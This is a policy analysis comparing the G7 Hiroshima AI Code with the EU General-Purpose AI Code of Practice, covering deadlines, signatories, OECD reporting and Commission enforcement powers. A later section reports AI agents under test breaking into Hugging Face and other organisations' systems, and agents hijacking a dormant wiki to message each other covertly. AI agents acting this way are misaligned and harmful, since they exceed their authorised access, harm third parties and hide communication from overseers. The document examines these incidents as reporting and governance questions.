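| 19 April | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Disclose the policy; no date |
| Before 1 June | Complete a full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable | Test at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment" |
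| 1 June | Give the AI Office the Model Report | Publish a transparency report; no date |
| 1 December | Update the Model Report | Keep reports up to date |
| 1 June 2028 | Review the framework | Update policies regularly |

The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In this case, the four-week deadline comes first. A framework is confirmed once it has passed the company's own approval procedures. The company must then deliver it to the AI Office within five business days, but the Office does not approve it. After release, the company must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

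The Model Report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. The six-month update applies to a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

The risk assessment depends on **risk tiers**, levels of danger that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. For cyber offence, a tier might begin where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company also sets **acceptance criteria**, the rules for using the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going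 ahead, and if necessary withhold the model from the market.

Under action 1 of the G7 Code, a company should seek to ensure that its systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 also asks organisations not to develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Neither code sets a level of risk that every company must stay below. The EU Code requires a company to define its own limit in advance, justify it and show its reasoning to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

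If something goes wrong after release, the EU Code sets deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- **10 days** for a death;
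- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines come from the EU Code. Article 55 of the Act requires reporting only "without undue delay", and the G7 Code sets no deadline.

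### Whether the difference lies only in the "how"

In the Interface brief, Prović and her co-author Lisa Soder argue that the G7 Code, the EU Code and several other frameworks share the same core principles. The one exception in substance is copyright, they write, where the EU Code reflects existing EU law. They see the other key differences as the EU Code's more prescriptive approach, the enforceable law behind it and its unusually open drafting process.

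Prović works at the AI Office, which organised the drafting of the EU Code. The brief discloses this and states that the views are the authors' own and that the Commission may review what its staff publish. The claim also suits the AI Office, because a code that formalises an international consensus is easier to defend against foreign criticism than one that imposes new European ideas.

The claim is largely right about managing the risks of the most capable models. Actions 1, 2, 5 and 6 all have close counterparts, and in the example above the two codes set out similar work, with dates and prescribed documents on the EU side.

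The claim does not hold for the eleven actions as a whole. Actions 8 and 9 cover work that Articles 53 and 55 do not require of any provider, and action 10 calls for developers to help write standards that the Act only rewards them for following. Action 7 has a counterpart in the Act but not in the EU Code. Publishing red-teaming results is a different duty from giving them to a regulator in confidence, because only publication lets outsiders check the company's conclusions. This is so even though the choice of audience under actions 3 and 4 could be described as a matter of "how". The EU also requires things that the G7 never requested, such as a public summary of training content. These differences would remain even if the G7 Code became binding.

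## What voluntary and binding mean in practice

Both codes are voluntary, and a company breaks no law by ignoring either. Ignoring the G7 Code creates no other duty. But a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with the AI Act, and if it ignores the EU Code, it must show its compliance in some other way.

### Reporting under the G7 Code

A company can endorse the G7 Code with a public statement. It can also take the more demanding step of filing a report under the OECD reporting framework. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2024 the G7 asked it to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the G7 Code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting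 system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

Organisations describe their practices, methods and governance structures in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a simpler version of the framework to attract smaller firms, with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI systems. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By 30 November the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, some from organisations that were not on the list of pledges, such as Anthropic. At least 15 of the 25 first-round organisations reported again.

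The number of reports is a poor measure of how many leading developers take part. The OECD list for 2026 includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publication, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the G7 Code. Its analysis of the first round found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). But that analysis was based on what the organisations had written about themselves.

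### Signing the EU Code

A company signs the EU Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 and 21 in September, after eight names were removed from the list and one was added. The Commission's page gives no reason, but none of the eight was a major model developer.

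Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all, as reported in MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). (In July 2026 Meta did sign the separate EU code on AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*.)

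| Company | OECD report by November 2026 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed at least once | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | Pledged, not filed | Signed in full |
| xAI | Not filed | Signed one chapter |
| Meta | Not filed | Declined |

Signing the EU Code helps a company demonstrate compliance, but the Code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute copy, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Following a harmonised standard would give a company more protection because it carries a presumption of conformity, whereas the Commission may find that adherence to the Code is insufficient evidence.

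Signing still has considerable practical benefits. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the EU Code. Companies that do not adhere to it must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the EU Code's measures. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

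The gap analysis makes the EU Code less optional than it looks, because a company that refuses to sign may still have to compare its practices with the Code.

### Three companies compared

If a company endorses the G7 Code and then does nothing, no authority can punish it for breaking its word, because the G7 did not create one. The endorsement might still matter in a private dispute. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* argues that the G7 Code can serve as a reference in contracts and influence how courts decide liability for harm, but it names no case in which this has happened. If the company also sells a general-purpose model in the EU, the AI Act applies to it regardless of which codes it has endorsed.

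A company that refuses the EU Code, as Meta did, must still meet every duty in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if its model is in the upper tier. It can choose different methods from those in the EU Code, but it has to persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate.

A company that signs the EU Code and falls short of it has not necessarily broken the law. For example, a signatory that takes eight days to report a serious cybersecurity breach has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but the Act requires a report "without undue delay". The Commission would have to decide whether the delay was undue, and the company could no longer cite its adherence to the Code as evidence that it was not. In 2025 the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith, because the Code had only recently been published. That reason is less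 persuasive more than a year later. A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but the Act would still apply to it.

### The Commission's powers and first steps

Before August 2026 the Commission relied on companies' goodwill to examine their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried officials. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once its powers took effect.

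Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, traces to separate articles of the Act:

- **Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and other information from a provider.
- **Model evaluations (Article 92).** It can test a model and require access to it.
- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
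- **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million. Stan points out that the Commission can fine a provider for refusing an information request even if the underlying conduct was lawful. A company that leaves an OECD question unanswered faces no comparable consequence.

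The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, its requests of 24 August went to providers of general-purpose models, and those with models in the upper tier received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

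On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly mention a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. No recall, market restriction or fine for a model provider appears to have followed by early December.

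Staffing may limit how far the Commission can go. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). About 33 models had already passed the upper-tier threshold a year earlier, or roughly one model per person. The Commission then added 38 people to the AI Office as a whole, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) also describes confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, which could reveal problems that a small team would miss.

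### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had signed the EU Code and filed OECD reports.

Action 4 of the G7 Code clearly covers the Hugging Face case because it calls for incident reports before and after release, but it does not specify what a report should contain. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU Code requires a provider to follow its initial five-day report with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it has detected, such as near misses.

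Lawyers disagree about whether the EU duty applied. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 concerns models already on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But Stan reported that OpenAI had confirmed two models were involved, including its flagship, Sol. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the exclusion is harder to rely on. The Commission's view that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market could also matter.

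Accounts of what the EU knew also differ. Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents privately before making them public. Both accounts could be true if the Commission kept the information to itself. The officials gave no dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline. The Commission could not yet have fined anyone in July, even if OpenAI had missed the deadline.

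The Commission's new powers mattered more afterwards. The AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October. In November, Uuk described further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Under the G7 Code, a government dissatisfied with a company's account can only ask again.

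A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whether the duty to report is voluntary or binding. A separate incident exposed this weakness in both codes. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when. Nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the EU Code's deadlines applied, if any.

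### Whether a voluntary code is enough until the law applies

In 2023, Vestager and others argued for an interim code. Their argument holds only if companies adopt the code, outsiders can check what the companies do, and law follows soon.

Most of the large American companies have filed OECD reports, but Meta and xAI have not. They are also the two that declined all or part of the EU Code. This is to be expected with voluntary schemes, since the companies that object most to a measure stay out. A report also proves only that a company answered the questions, not that it carried out the eleven actions in the Hiroshima Code.

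The evidence that outsiders can check is weaker. Anyone can read the OECD reports and compare a company's answers with its later conduct, which they could not do in 2023. But readers have no right to see the tests or documents behind an answer. Küsters notes that the public knew only what the companies were willing to disclose about the Hugging Face break-in. The three civil society groups pointed out in their open letter that the EU has not fully solved this problem either. They also asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

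Law followed the G7 agreement within two years in the EU, but mostly has not elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no developer at the frontier. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included risk assessment and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes China and the United States, where companies build most of the leading models. It therefore omits some binding rules, such as California's law on frontier models, which covers safety incidents.

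The argument for an interim code is therefore strongest for the EU, but even there it was only partly right, because outsiders had little means of checking whether developers followed the code before binding law applied. In countries where no binding law is expected, the G7 Code may be the only detailed set of expectations a developer faces.

### Reasons to keep the G7 Code

That wider reach is the main reason to keep the G7 Code now that the AI Act applies. In May 2024, Japan launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that supported the Hiroshima process, most of them outside the G7. The G7 Code also covers testing before release, where the Act's application is disputed.

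Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, want to turn the G7 Code into a common framework. They start from the fact that most global companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries. If each country writes its own rules, those companies pay to comply several times over. The two authors compared the rules of the G7 members and found that they already overlapped heavily with the G7 Code, so they see it as a natural basis for compatible laws. They propose adding:

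- a shared vocabulary for AI governance;
- stronger frameworks for managing risk, and common standards across the AI lifecycle;
- better ways to involve affected groups;
- means of redress for people harmed by AI;
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI.

They acknowledge that non-binding texts carry no guarantee that anyone will follow them, but respond that countries can write the G7 Code's content into national law. The overlap they found is less encouraging than it sounds, because rules based on the same principles can still require different work, as the two codes do on transparency. A shared vocabulary would help, and is probably the easiest of their proposals to achieve.

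The EU Code might make a common framework less necessary if companies apply its safety measures everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether they will. Some scholars expect companies to sell the same model worldwide and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures apply to the model itself, so companies will find it cheaper to follow them in every market. Both could be right about different duties. A safeguard built into a model can protect users in Japan or Brazil, but the confidential report on that model goes only to the AI Office. An OECD report is less detailed, but any government can read it.

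A company cannot submit its OECD report as proof that it complies with EU law. The OECD states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", and the Commission has not said it will accept the reports as sufficient. An OECD report must also leave out confidential information, whereas the EU Code's Model Report contains details that companies usually keep confidential.

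A company can still reuse much of its work. Its description of how it manages risk could supply text for both the G7 report and its EU documentation, provided that it adds the evidence and detail the EU requires. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its existing safety practices fit the EU Code and other emerging legal requirements. The same material could help answer the OECD's questions, so the G7 report would be a small additional task for a company that has already done the work for the EU.
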